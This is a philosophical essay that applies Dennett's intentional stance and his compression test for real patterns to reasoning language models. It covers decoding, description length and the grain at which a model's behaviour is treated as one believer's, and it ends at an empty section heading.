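# Real patterns and the choice of grain in interpreting a reasoning model

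## What there is to interpret in a reasoning model

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length before it answers a question. People tend to describe these models in terms of belief, saying that a model thought the answer was B, spotted an error, and changed its mind. Whether that can ever be literally true is a question in the philosophy of mind. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) did most to develop one well-known answer, which is roughly that a thing has beliefs if treating it as a believer is a good way to predict what it will do. He later made the idea more precise with a test based on compression, in which talk of belief picks out order in behaviour that a fuller description would take far more space to state.

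Reasoning models raise a problem for this approach that people and animals mostly don't. Their behaviour can be described at very different scales. An observer can try to predict the next token, the course of a whole chain of reasoning, or what the model does over thousands of separate runs, and attributing beliefs that help with one of these predictions may be useless for another.

### From question to answer

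Language models operate on tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model is a network of simple units, and training sets the strength of the connections between them. Those strengths are its weights. One run of the network, a forward pass, takes in the text so far and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, write the quantity as

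$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \text{token}_2, \ldots, \text{token}_{i-1}).$$

A much simpler program then picks one token and adds it to the end of the text, and the longer text goes back through the network. The context is all the text the network receives at a given step, including its own earlier output.

The picking usually involves chance. Lecture slides from the University of Washington contrast greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest token, with sampling, which draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If the network gives token $w$ a score $s(w)$, then at temperature $T$ the probability of $w$ is

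$$P_T(w) = \frac{e^{s(w)/T}}{\sum_{w'} e^{s(w')/T}}.$$

Suppose a model has only two possible answers to a question, and at temperature 1 it gives C with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. With the same weights and the same question, the probability of C rises to about 0.84 at temperature 0.5 and falls to about 0.60 at temperature 2. Near temperature zero, the system prints C every time. How often the model answers C therefore depends partly on the temperature, which the user can change. Millière and Buckner report this as one reason to distrust estimates of a model's confidence that rest on repeated trials.

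In the standard design, the text determines everything that passes from one forward pass to the next. Servers store intermediate results to save work, but they could recompute all of them from the context. The weights and the context fix the probabilities from which the next token is randomly sampled.

Reasoning models share all of this with other models, but they also produce a reasoning trace, the text that a model writes for itself between the question and the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a model that produces long traces. The company instructed the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. For each question it sampled 16 outputs, scored them, and adjusted the weights to make the above-average ones more probable. The score depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the output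 kept to the format, not on the quality of the reasoning. Traces still grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and the model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in passages where the text goes back over its own earlier steps. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also found that "wait" and "alternatively" often mark the places where a trace reconsiders what came before.

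Millière and Buckner explain that a single forward pass cannot solve some problems with many steps that must be done in order. The extra text helps the model solve them because once it writes an intermediate result into the context, every later pass can use that result.

According to OpenAI's developer guide, current reasoning traces range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. OpenAI hides its models' traces from users, though they still take up room in the context. Models released before GPT-5.6 drop earlier traces at the next turn by default, while GPT-5.6 models keep them where they can. Someone interpreting such a model from outside therefore sees only part of its behaviour, and a software setting can change which part later behaviour depends on.

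One set of weights serves many contexts at the same time, and ordinary use doesn't change them. Here, an "instance" is the weights together with one particular context, and "branches" are continuations sampled from the same starting text. DeepSeek's 16 outputs per question were 16 branches, and nothing written in one could affect what came next in another.

### Three stances and a theory of belief

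Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asked how someone might predict the moves of a chess-playing computer, and distinguished three strategies.

In the physical stance, a predictor works out what the machine will do from its actual physical state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle but is hopeless in practice, except when something breaks. Someone who correctly predicts that a computer will do nothing because it isn't plugged in is using the physical stance. In the design stance, the predictor ignores what the machine is made of, assumes that each part will do its job, and follows the program's instructions to the next move. Dennett noted that this stance has levels of its own, since the parts might be transistors, multipliers, or whole routines for generating strategies. In the intentional stance, the predictor also assumes that the design is good, ascribes information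 and goals to the computer, and expects it to make the most rational move given those.

The same options apply to a reasoning model. An engineer could in principle track electrical charge through the chips. From the design stance, one can trace the arithmetic of a forward pass or, much more loosely, say that a correct answer is likely because training rewarded correct answers. From the intentional stance, one supposes the model wants to answer the question and believes the answer is C, and so predicts it will print C.

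Dennett acknowledged that the intentional stance is risky. It fails wherever a system's design falls short of rational, and using it doesn't reveal in advance where that will be. It also works only if the system is largely rational. If a system believed various things but none of their consequences, its beliefs would be compatible with any behaviour, however stupid, so we couldn't use them to predict what it would do.

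In 1971 Dennett claimed only that ascribing beliefs to the chess computer works, and that a thing counts as an intentional system relative to the strategy of somebody trying to predict it. He did not conclude that the computer really has beliefs. Interpretationism goes further. In the version used here, a system has a belief if and only if supposing that it does predicts or explains its behaviour well enough. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) give almost the same definition in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, where a system has beliefs, desires and intentions just in case "its behavior is well explained by the hypothesis that it has such states".

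Everything then depends on what "well explained" means, and Lederman and Mahowald give three criteria. The hypothesis has to make sufficiently accurate predictions. It needs power, meaning that it predicts across many independently specifiable circumstances. And it has to be tractable, meaning that its predictions are easy to derive. An apple's "desire" to reach the ground is a tractable explanation of its fall but has no power, because we can identify the desire only from the fall itself. A person's desire for coffee is a far better explanation of what the person does. It predicts that they will stop after several cups and may well want another tomorrow, and although it is less accurate than atomic physics, its tractability more than makes up for that. ELIZA, an early chatbot, might convince someone for an hour that it had beliefs, but that wouldn't mean beliefs explained its behaviour well,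 because a description of it as a lookup table would predict that behaviour better, mistakes included.

An interpretationist can argue that it makes sense to attribute beliefs to language models because doing so makes their behavior easy to predict. Lederman and Mahowald imagine telling a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asking what Lu is like. The model replies that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. An explanation of this reply in terms of the weights and training data would be correct but nearly impossible to use. If we instead say that the model believes Lu is a French history professor, we can make most of the same predictions with almost no effort.

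*AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes versions of interpretationism in two ways, both taken from the philosopher William Child. On a constitutive version, having a belief consists in being interpretable as having it, while on a non-constitutive version the two merely always go together. A pure version requires only interpretability, while a supplemented one adds background conditions, perhaps to avoid attributing beliefs to thermometers. Representationalists reject all these versions because they hold that a belief requires an inner state that carries its content and plays the right causal role.

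### Three grains

The definition of interpretationism refers to a system's "behaviour" without specifying what that includes, and a reasoning model has no obvious default. For a person, the answer is almost obvious. Behaviour is the sequence of things one body does over some decades, and a good interpretation has to account for all of it.

A grain, as the word is used here, is the stretch of behaviour treated as the conduct of one believer. Three of them matter.

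At the grain of a single token prediction, the model's conduct is the set of probabilities over possible next tokens that one forward pass produces. That conduct has no earlier and later parts, so nothing in it could count as changing one's mind.

At the grain of the reasoning trace, the conduct to interpret is everything the model writes from the end of the question to the answer. An interpreter can speak of the model holding a view, testing it and dropping it, because those things might show up in the sequence of text.

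At the grain of the model across contexts, the behavior to interpret is what the same weights do wherever people run them. This includes repeated runs of one question, rewordings of it, and the same question after a user has insisted on a wrong answer. A belief attributed at this grain has to help predict behavior across all these cases. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives a reason to expect this to be hard: changing the context easily changes what a language model appears to believe, and models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

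### Believer, behaviour and vocabulary

People arguing about whether reasoning models have beliefs often conflate three choices: what has the belief, which behaviour it should predict, and what vocabulary to use for the prediction. Choosing a grain settles which behaviour to predict, but not the other two.

Philosophers disagree about what holds the beliefs we attribute to a language model. David Chalmers, in the abstract of his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, considers the abstract model and the particular hardware, but prefers a virtual entity bound to the memory thread of a conversation. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue that the believer could be a character, the person-like figure that takes shape between a user and one or more models as each anticipates the other. They are answering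 Jonathan Birch, who points out that ten exchanges in one chat might run on ten copies of the model in ten data centres. As Keeling and Street read Birch, a single forward pass might in principle have momentary mental states, but no continuing mind runs through the conversation. Chalmers and Keeling and Street propose different believers even though they start from roughly the same stretch of behaviour, a conversation.

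Prediction can also inform this choice. Keeling and Street describe two friends playing Dungeons and Dragons as a queen and a bard. Ascribing beliefs to these characters predicts the game far better than neuroscience would. But they argue that the characters do not qualify as extra minds, because a simpler and more robust account of the game needs only the two players.

The choice of vocabulary is the choice of stance, and grain does not determine it. Someone might say of a single forward pass that the model expects the letter C, which describes one token in terms of belief, or say that traces with many occurrences of "wait" tend to run long, which is a statistical remark about thousands of traces. The familiar remark that a language model "just predicts the next token" combines the smallest stretch of behaviour with a mechanical vocabulary, and makes it sound as if the one forced the other.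 Millière and Buckner call a related mistake the redescription fallacy: inferring that predicting tokens is all the trained system does from the fact that training minimised errors in next-token prediction.

### An invented case

The numbers in the following example come from no experiment. It is made up, and it is simpler than real data would be.

A reasoning model receives a multiple-choice question with four options, A to D, and writes a trace of 3,000 tokens. At token 400 the text is arguing for B with no sign of doubt. An experimenter makes copies of the trace up to that point and adds to each an instruction to answer immediately. The result is called a forced answer. The forced answer is C in 70% of the copies and B in the other 30%. The original trace keeps arguing for B until token 1,900, then switches to C and stays with it through the final answer. The experimenter then runs the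 same question from the beginning 20 more times. Of these fresh runs, 14 end in C and 6 in B.

What did the model believe at token 400?

Someone following the trace would have said B and predicted the next 1,500 tokens rather well on that basis, while someone who saw only the forced answers would have said C and been right about how the trace ended. But the instruction to answer immediately is new text, so the forced answers come from contexts that the original trace never contained. The fresh runs also favour C, at the same 70% rate. Perhaps the 400 tokens of argument for B had no effect on the model's usual answer, or perhaps the match is a coincidence. The 70% might be the strength of one belief, or only the proportion of instances that come to hold a different one.

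## Dennett's test for a real pattern

Asking what the model believed at token 400 assumes that it had beliefs. In *Real Patterns* (*The Journal of Philosophy*), Dennett (1991) asked the more basic question of whether beliefs exist at all. Philosophers mostly held either that beliefs are as real as viruses or that they are no more real than banshees and science will eventually do without them. Dennett wanted a position in between, and knew that some of his critics considered this evasive.

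### Centres of gravity and lost socks

Dennett's usual comparison was with centres of gravity. An object's centre of gravity is a mathematical point that may lie in empty space, as a ring's does. Yet we can use that one point to calculate whether a loaded lorry will tip over on a bend, without considering every crate on board. The philosopher Peter Smith objected that such points are only useful fictions, because the Earth and the Moon aren't really two points pulling on each other. Fred Dretske objected that they are perfectly real. Dennett was amused that both meant this as a criticism of his view.

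He then made up another point, "Dennett's lost sock center", which is the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he had ever lost. It is as precisely defined as a centre of gravity, and if abstract objects exist in general, it exists too. But it is useless, because including it doesn't improve any calculation. Dennett set aside whether abstract objects exist and asked which of them deserve a place in our descriptions because they help us represent real forces and properties. He thought that beliefs, like centres of gravity, deserve such a place.

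To make this more than an analogy, Dennett needed a way to tell useful descriptions from useless ones without relying on taste, and he found it in data compression.

### The six frames

Dennett printed six pictures, or "frames", each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same program made them all by printing ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, which gives five black squares with white gaps between them. He named this pattern bar code. The program also adds noise by printing some dots in the wrong colour. The frames differ only in their noise rate, which is 1% in D, 10% in B, 25% in A and C, 33% in E and 50% in F. The bars in D look almost perfect. Nobody can see them in F, because a dot that is wrong half the time gives no information about its correct colour.

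Suppose someone wants to send one of these frames to a friend. They could send the bit map, which gives the colour of every dot in turn and takes 900 bits whether or not the frame has a pattern. Or they could send a description of the pattern with a list of exceptions, such as "ten black, ten white and so on, except for dots 57, 88 and the rest".

Dennett didn't calculate how long these lists would be, but it is easy to do. The crudest method gives each wrong dot's number, at ten bits apiece. That is fine for the nine or so wrong dots in D, but the ninety in B would already use up 900 bits. A better code takes advantage of the fact that there are only so many ways to pick $k$ wrong dots out of 900. The list has to single out one of them, which takes $\log_2 \binom{900}{k}$ bits. If the noise rate is $p$, this comes to roughly $900 \times H(p)$, where

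$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

is the binary entropy, the average number of bits it takes to record whether something with probability $p$ happened.

| Frame | Noise rate | Wrong dots expected | Bits to list them | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 9 | 73 | 827 |
| B | 10% | 90 | 422 | 478 |
| A and C | 25% | 225 | 730 | 170 |
| E | 33% | 297 | 823 | 77 |
| F | 50% | 450 | 900 | 0 |

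The bits needed to state the pattern must be subtracted from the savings in the last column, and their number depends on the code. In ordinary computer text, at eight bits per character, the words "ten black then ten white" take 192 bits, which is more than the whole saving in frame A. A sender and receiver who already share a short code for repeating stripes would need only a few bits. Frame F has no saving, so describing it as bar code takes slightly more bits than the bit map.

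The sender can't shorten the message by just sending the letter F, because the receiver would have to know which frame that meant. A general system needs a different name for each of the $2^{900}$ possible frames, so the names would have to be 900 bits long.

### What the rule counts as real

Dennett counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". He adapts this test from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, under which a series is random if the shortest program that produces it is about as long as the series.

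Because of the last clause, a pattern can be real when nobody has noticed it. If someone rewrote frame B in hexadecimal, which would group the dots in fours, we would no longer see the bars because groups of four don't line up with bars of ten. The data would still be just as compressible. Dennett also mentions an experiment in which expert chess players could accurately recall a position from a real game after a glance, but did much worse when the same pieces were on random squares. Novices found both boards equally hard. The order in the real position is there for novices too, but they can't use it yet. In *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, Gładziejewski (2025) argues that how well a description captures a regularity is a mathematical fact, while the choice among several good descriptions depends on the aims and limits of whoever uses them.

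As Dennett explains in a footnote, a short computer routine generated his pseudo-random noise, so anyone with the routine and its starting value could reproduce every "random" dot. Frame F therefore has a short description, and by the letter of his rule it contains a real pattern, even though it was supposed to be the frame where the pattern had disappeared. Dennett doesn't discuss this consequence of the clause. Brons (2019), in *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs*, recreated the frames using real random numbers, which almost certainly closes the loophole.

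### Does the test exclude anything?

McAllister (2026) argues in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* that if any pattern is real, then all of them are. Any set of data is the sum of whatever pattern you like and a remainder. For example, oceanographers split the same measurements of sea level in several ways, finding an ellipsoid, which they attribute to the Earth's rotation, broad hills and valleys due to uneven gravity, and smaller variations due to tides, currents and wind. McAllister sees no principled point at which to stop and call the remaining patterns bogus.

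But being able to split the data in some way isn't enough to pass Dennett's test. Frame D could also be described as single dots alternating between black and white along each row, with exceptions. Each ten-dot bar contains five dots that fit this description and five that don't, so about half the dots in the frame are exceptions. Listing them takes the full 900 bits, so the description fails the test. Most frames have no description much shorter than the bit map. Whatever code people use, fewer than one in 500 possible frames can have a description at least ten bits shorter, because there are too few short descriptions.

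McAllister has a stronger argument, about causes. Suppose the same cause contributes the same pattern to the data from two experiments, but other influences add much more noise to one set. The pattern might compress the less noisy set and not the other. It would then pass the test for being real in only one experiment, although the cause was at work in both. That is a serious defect for anyone who wants to know what produced the data. Frames D and F are roughly such a case.

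This is less of a problem for Dennett, who wasn't testing for causes. He thought an "indiscernible pattern" was close to a contradiction, like a silent symphony, and he was willing to resist the idea that bar code is in F even though he had written the program. With beliefs, there may be no such program. Brons points out that the analogy works only if the noisy frames come first and the pattern is an idealisation we see in them. Likewise, we start with a person's behaviour, irregularities included, and then ask whether talk of belief describes it. Dennett also printed a second set of frames, with no clean original, in which the bars gradually sharpened out of a blur.

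### Betting on the next dot

How exactly we need to describe a frame depends on our purpose. When every dot matters, we describe frame A as bar code with a list of exceptions. When we only need to know that A is bar code with 25% noise, we can treat A and C as the same, although many of their individual dots differ. Sometimes we ignore the noise and call the frame bar code, or remove the noise, as a copy editor corrects misspellings.

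The receiver needs the full list of exceptions to rebuild the frame. "Bar code with 25% noise" is far shorter than the bit map, but it leaves out which dots are wrong, so it doesn't pass the rule's test. Dennett therefore used gambling to show that a loose description like this can still be useful.

Jones and Brown are betting on the next dot in a series. Jones predicts a plain bar code pattern in data as noisy as frame E, expects to be wrong 33% of the time, and seeks odds that allow for this. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, and uses a much more complicated pattern that is wrong only 5% of the time. Brown says that Jones's pattern is an illusion. Jones replies that he would be broke if it were.

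As an invented example, suppose each bet is a dollar at even odds, and Jones makes 34 cents per bet on average while Brown makes 90. Brown's predictions take longer to work out. If Jones can place three bets in the time Brown takes to place one, Jones makes an average of $1.02 in that time and Brown makes 90 cents, even though Jones predicts less accurately.

Compression is a different way to compare the two patterns, by the total number of bits needed to state each one and list its errors. Over 900 dots, a list of Brown's errors would take about 258 bits and a list of Jones's about 823. Brown's total is therefore smaller as long as the more complicated pattern takes fewer than 565 extra bits to state. If both totals are under 900 bits, both patterns are real under the rule. In that case, Brown may well have the better pattern but has no grounds for calling Jones's an illusion.

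Dennett thought this trade-off between simplicity and accuracy was everywhere. A bird that eats insects tracks them one at a time, while an anteater just averages over the area where the ants are. Engineers mostly use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's, though they know Newton's is slightly wrong. The right choice depends on how dangerous the errors are and how much calculation the predictor can do.

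Unlike the printed frames, the bets also involve predicting the future. A description can compress all the data so far without helping to predict what comes next. McAllister therefore reads Dennett as having two criteria, economy of description and projectability. A pattern is projectable if it supports better-than-chance predictions about new data. Dennett moves from one criterion to the other without much comment. Someone attributing beliefs wants both, since a list of beliefs that only summarized what a person had already done would be of little use.

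Jones and Brown bet on the same dots, but in the invented case of the reasoning model, one observer bet on the next 1,500 tokens and the other on how the trace would end, so their winnings are harder to compare.

### From cells to a chess player

Printed dots don't do anything, so they are still very different from believers. Dennett's intermediate example was the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It runs on a grid of square cells, each on or off, and one rule updates all the cells at every time step. Each cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, the cell will be on at the next step. Otherwise it will be off.

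A horizontal row of three "on" cells becomes a column at the next tick. The middle cell has two neighbours on, so it stays on. The two end cells have only one each, so they go off. The cells directly above and below the middle each have three, so they come on. At the following tick, the column turns back into a row.

Someone who predicts a Life grid cell by cell is taking the physical stance. Nothing in the grid is hidden or random, so anyone who applies the rule correctly will always predict it correctly. But this takes a lot of work, because they have to check every cell at every tick.

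Some arrangements allow a shortcut. The best known is the glider, a group of five "on" cells that changes shape for four ticks and then returns to its original shape one cell further down and to the right. Someone who recognises a glider can predict, without thousands of rounds of counting neighbours, that in 4,000 ticks it will be 1,000 cells further down and 1,000 to the right, provided nothing gets in the way. Stray debris can destroy a glider, and so can an arrangement called the eater, which consumes it in four ticks and then repairs itself. Predictions about gliders therefore need a "usually", unlike predictions about cells. The description also now includes an object that moves across the grid and remains the same object, although the cells themselves never move.

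With enough gliders and eaters, one could in principle build a universal Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that can run any program by reading and writing symbols on a tape. Streams of gliders can serve as the tape. The science writer William Poundstone estimated that a version that could also copy itself would need about $10^{13}$ cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres across if each cell were a millimetre wide. An observer who recognises the machine can predict what it will do from its symbols, internal states and table of instructions, which takes vastly less work than tracking the gliders. But if debris drifts in and breaks the machine, the observer can no longer use the table to predict anything.

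Suppose the machine is running a chess program and playing against itself. The observer can stop following the computation, take the intentional stance and ask what a good player would do. Dennett compares working out White's best move in your head with calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks, which is roughly $10^{18}$ cell updates. Taking this stance adds the risk that the program plays badly, and debris can still stop the game.

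Dennett mentions, but doesn't count, the key that links chess moves to streams of gliders. Without it, an observer can't use "White will take the queen with the rook" to predict anything about cells. The key might be very long, but the same key works for every move of every game.

### From the chess player to people

Dennett thought the savings in effort were just as large in everyday life. If you throw a brick at someone, you can easily predict that they will duck, because they see it coming and don't want it to hit them. No one could predict this by following light from the brick to the eye, and then chemical signals from nerve to nerve.

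One correct prediction is not much evidence of belief, though, as with the apple that "desires" to reach the ground. Mark Richard raised a similar case against Dennett, a lectern that supposedly wants to stay where it is. Dennett (1994) answered in *Get Real* that the intentional stance gives us no advantage there, since we can predict that the lectern will stay put at least as well from the physical stance. The patterns that justify talk of belief consist in the success of a huge number of somewhat noisy generalisations, and we can produce new ones as needed just by assuming that the person is rational.

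Dennett also accepted that some unimaginably long list of physical conditions would predict everything the intentional stance predicts. He didn't think this mattered, because such a list must also exist for "is a herbivore", and nobody concludes from this that there are no herbivores.

### Mild realism and its rivals

Dennett described his view as mild realism, and *Real Patterns* compares it with four others. All five concern folk psychology, our everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs and desires. Their proponents accept, at least for the sake of argument, that folk psychology seems to predict behaviour well, but they disagree about why it does and what follows.

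Jerry Fodor took the strongest view, which Dennett called "industrial-strength Realism". He held that beliefs are real only if the pattern we see in behaviour matches a cleaner pattern in the brain, made of formulas in a language of thought.

Donald Davidson, like Dennett, looked for the pattern in behaviour. But he thought two equally good interpretations of a person differ only as Fahrenheit and Celsius do, while Dennett thought they could make conflicting predictions. In an earlier essay, which *Grokking the Intentional Stance* summarises, Dennett had argued that in some cases there is no fact about exactly what a person believes, although it is an objective matter which cases these are.

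Richard Rorty thought that the pattern was only in the eye of the beholder, and might have attributed the apparent success of folk psychology to people encouraging one another. Dennett replied that astrologers encourage one another too, but nobody has ever got rich by betting on astrology, only by selling it.

Paul Churchland was an eliminative materialist, which means he denied that there are beliefs. He admired folk psychology as a method of prediction but expected neuroscience to find a pattern so much better that people would give up folk psychology. Dennett thought this was possible but saw it as a hunch. A fully detailed description of the brain would certainly explain some of what folk psychology leaves as noise, but it might be too cumbersome for anyone to want to use.

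Dennett granted that when two predictions conflict, the more detailed one wins. Physical-stance predictions override design-stance ones, which override intentional-stance ones, but the more detailed predictions usually require too much computation to be practical. If a complete physical calculation showed that someone would catch the brick instead of ducking, the calculation would be right, but it would not finish until long after the brick had landed.

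## Measuring a pattern by description length and cost

Several descriptions can pass Dennett's rule at once. Jones's pattern and Brown's could both pass, and so might descriptions of a reasoning model at each of the three grains. To say that one description predicts and compresses better than another, we need a common measure, but the most natural one is impossible to calculate.

### The shortest program

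Chaitin's definition of randomness, which Dennett adapted, goes back to the 1960s, when Ray Solomonoff and Andrey Kolmogorov independently arrived at the same idea. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, contrast two strings of a million digits. One repeats 01 throughout, so a very short program can print it, roughly "print '01' half a million times". The other records a million tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the string itself can print it.

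The length of the shortest program is the string's Kolmogorov complexity. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define it as

$$K_U(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\},$$

where $U$ is the machine or programming language that runs the program $p$, and $|p|$ is the program's length in bits.

The length of the shortest program that prints a string depends on the language, but between any two general-purpose languages it differs by at most a constant that is the same for every string. This is because one can write an interpreter in either language that runs programs from the other. Adding the interpreter to the start of a program from the other language makes it run in the first, so the constant is roughly the interpreter's length. It hardly matters for a billion bits of data, but it can easily outweigh everything else in the description of a frame of 900 dots. Someone could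 even design a language in which a single character means "print this frame". Suñé and Martínez follow the usual advice to choose a very small reference machine, which leaves little room for such tricks.

To see why nobody can calculate $K$ in general, suppose somebody had a program that did. They could build it into a second program that goes through all possible strings in order, stops at the first one whose complexity is over a million bits, and prints it. The second program might be only a few thousand bits long. It would then be a short program for a string that supposedly has no short program, which is a contradiction. (If the first program were itself longer than a million bits, a larger number would do.)

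Chaitin proved the stronger result that, in any given formal system, nobody can prove that a particular string's complexity exceeds a certain limit, although nearly all long strings exceed it. Finzi and colleagues report that the limit is often no more than a few thousand bits. So Brown can prove that Jones's noise has a pattern by finding one, but if the series is long enough, Jones can never prove that it has none. Likewise, nobody will be able to prove that a given description of a reasoning model's behaviour is the shortest possible.

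### A total that can be calculated

Gładziejewski turns to a substitute that anyone can calculate after settling on a code and some candidate models:

$$L(M) + L(D \mid M).$$

$L(M)$ is the number of bits needed to state a model $M$, and $L(D \mid M)$ is the number needed to state the data $D$ to someone who already has the model. "Bar code, with these exceptions" was a two-part code of this kind. The minimum description length principle is to choose the model with the smallest total, $L(M) + L(D \mid M)$.

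Gładziejewski tries this on the 16-digit string 0110111001101110. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example doesn't count the words "repeat $n$ times" and adds one bit for every wrong digit. The first three rows below show Gładziejewski's models.

| Model | Bits for the model | Wrong digits | Total at one bit per error | Total including where the errors are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "01" eight times | 2 | 10 | 12 | 15.0 |
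| "01101111" twice | 8 | 2 | 10 | 14.9 |
| The whole string | 16 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| "01101110" twice | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| "1110" four times | 4 | 2 | 6 | 10.9 |

Of those three models, "01101111" twice has the lowest score, at 10 bits. But the string is 01101110 written twice, and that model, which Gładziejewski doesn't list, scores 8 bits. So the winner of such a comparison is only the best of the models someone thought to try.

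"1110" four times appears better still, at 6 bits, but only because the counting is simplified. One bit per error isn't enough to identify which digits are wrong. There are 120 ways to choose two digits out of 16, so identifying the right pair takes $\log_2 120$, or about 6.9 bits. The last column includes the bits needed to locate the errors, but not the few needed to say how many there are. By that count, "01101110" twice is the best of the five.

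### From bits to bets

A list of exceptions works for models that make definite predictions, such as "the next digit is 1". For a model that gives probabilities, the standard code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for an outcome the model gave probability $p$. For example, if eight outcomes are equally likely, recording which one happened takes $-\log_2 \tfrac{1}{8} = 3$ bits. More likely outcomes get shorter codes, much as Morse code uses a single dot for E, the most common letter in English.

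When 10% of dots are wrong, a correct dot takes 0.15 bits to encode and a wrong one takes 3.32. The average is 0.469 bits per dot, so 900 dots take 422 bits, which matches the earlier count for the list of exceptions.

Adding up the bits for a whole series of outcomes gives $L(D \mid M) = -\log_2 P(D \mid M)$, so on the data already in hand, predicting well is the same as compressing well. The total depends on confidence as well as accuracy. An outcome that the model gave one chance in a thousand adds about 10 bits when it happens, and an outcome that the model gave zero probability has no code.

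Before anyone can score the claim "The model believes the answer is B", the interpreter has to assign a probability to the model answering B. Two people who agree about the belief may assign different probabilities, such as 99% and 80%.

Gładziejewski also connects the total to Bayesian reasoning, in which the probability of a model given the data is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it assigns to the data. The negative logarithms of these two factors are $L(M)$ and $L(D \mid M)$. Choosing a code for the models therefore has the same effect as deciding beforehand which models are more likely to be right.

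### Fitting the past

A description that compresses old data can fail on new data. Suppose an observer records whether a model answered each of 30 questions correctly, and the results are as random as coin tosses. The observer then checks 1,000 unrelated features of the questions, such as whether the number of commas is even, for one that matches the results. Any one feature has less than one chance in a thousand of matching 24 or more of the 30 results, but there is about an even chance that at least one of the 1,000 will.

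An observer who finds a feature that matches 24 of 30 binary results by chance can describe the results in about 19 bits instead of 30 by listing the six exceptions. On the next 30 questions, the feature will be right about half the time. This is overfitting, or tailoring a model to accidents in the data.

The two-part total gives some protection because the observer also has to tell the receiver which of the 1,000 features to use. This takes another 10 bits and removes nearly all of the saving. Stating the number of exceptions takes up to five more bits, which brings the total back above 30. Observers who report only the successful feature and don't account for the other 999 leave out most of $L(M)$.

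Counting bits on old data can't show that a regularity has since stopped, perhaps because a company has retrained the model. It is safer to fix the description first and then score it on data the interpreter hasn't seen. This is unusually easy with language models, because an experimenter can run them again.

McAllister doubts that new data should carry any special weight. In a final data set containing every observation science will ever make, the order in which people made the observations would surely have no bearing on which patterns are real. That seems right, but nobody has such a data set. We test on new data because an interpreter who already knows the results can pick a pattern to fit them.

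### Scoring on the same data

A total in bits is always for particular data, so comparing two descriptions by their totals makes sense only if both are for the same data. This is easy to forget when the descriptions are at different grains.

Suppose one interpreter predicts a 3,000-token trace token by token, using an average of one bit per token. Another predicts only the final answer and gives the actual answer, C, a probability of 0.7. The first interpreter needs 3,000 bits and the second needs about half a bit. This difference doesn't make the second interpreter 6,000 times better, because it didn't try to predict the trace.

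We could count the bits saved instead. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, spelling out the trace without any predictions takes about 50,000 bits, so the first interpreter saves about 47,000. The answer is one of four options and takes 2 bits, so the second saves about 1.5. The token-by-token interpreter now seems far ahead, but this comparison is just as uninformative, because much of that saving comes from knowing grammar and common phrases, which has nothing to do with what the model believes about the question.

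One remedy is to score both interpreters on the final answer alone. Finzi and colleagues define a conditional description length for cases like this, which gives the predictor some of the data and counts only the bits needed to encode the rest. Here the given data could be the question, or the question plus the first 400 tokens of the trace, as long as both interpreters get the same. The token-by-token interpreter can still predict the answer by sampling many continuations and counting how often each answer occurs. Another remedy is to make both interpreters encode the whole transcript, with a shared standard code for any part their own descriptions don't cover.

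The choice of data can still affect which pattern compresses best, since, as McAllister's argument implied, different noise can change the result. Suñé and Martínez point out that if you write any random string twice, that string counts as a real pattern in the result. They conclude that definitions like theirs are interesting only for data that come from actual research, and leave open what qualifies. This is a practical worry with language models, because an experimenter can write prompts that get a model to repeat almost anything thousands of times, and so produce data in which almost any description does well.

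### When the exact probabilities are known

Dennett's complete physical prediction of a person was imaginary, but something close to it exists for a language model, because the weights, which fit in a file, fix the exact probability of every next token. Finzi and colleagues note that no model of some data can have a better expected fit than the process that generated the data, so a belief description can beat the weights on $L(D \mid M)$ only by luck.

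This holds for longer stretches too. The probability of a whole trace is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the probability of a final answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the traces that lead to it. A description in terms of belief can therefore be better only if we also count its length or the computation needed to use it.

Description length helps less than one might expect. Suppose the network has 100 billion weights at 8 bits each. Using 800 billion bits to describe one trace of 50,000 bits would be absurd. But if the weights save 15.6 bits per token, as in the example above, they make up for their own length after about 51 billion tokens, or 17 million traces. This may happen sooner, because Finzi and colleagues explain that storing the weights directly can greatly overstate the information in them, and that encoding the training that produced them can take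 fewer bits. If the sender and receiver both already have the weights, $L(M)$ is close to zero from the start.

Finzi and colleagues estimate that running a network with $N$ weights over $D$ tokens takes about $2ND$ operations. Continuing a trace from token 400 to token 3,000 would take this network about $5 \times 10^{14}$ operations and produce one possible answer. Twenty continuations would take about $10^{16}$ operations and give only a rough idea of the odds. In a minute or two, a person can read the 400 tokens and see that they argue for B.

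Finzi and colleagues use the Game of Life to make the same point about observers in general. They argue that an observer with limited computation does better to learn what kinds of objects there are and how they behave than to apply the rule to every cell.

### Adding a cost term

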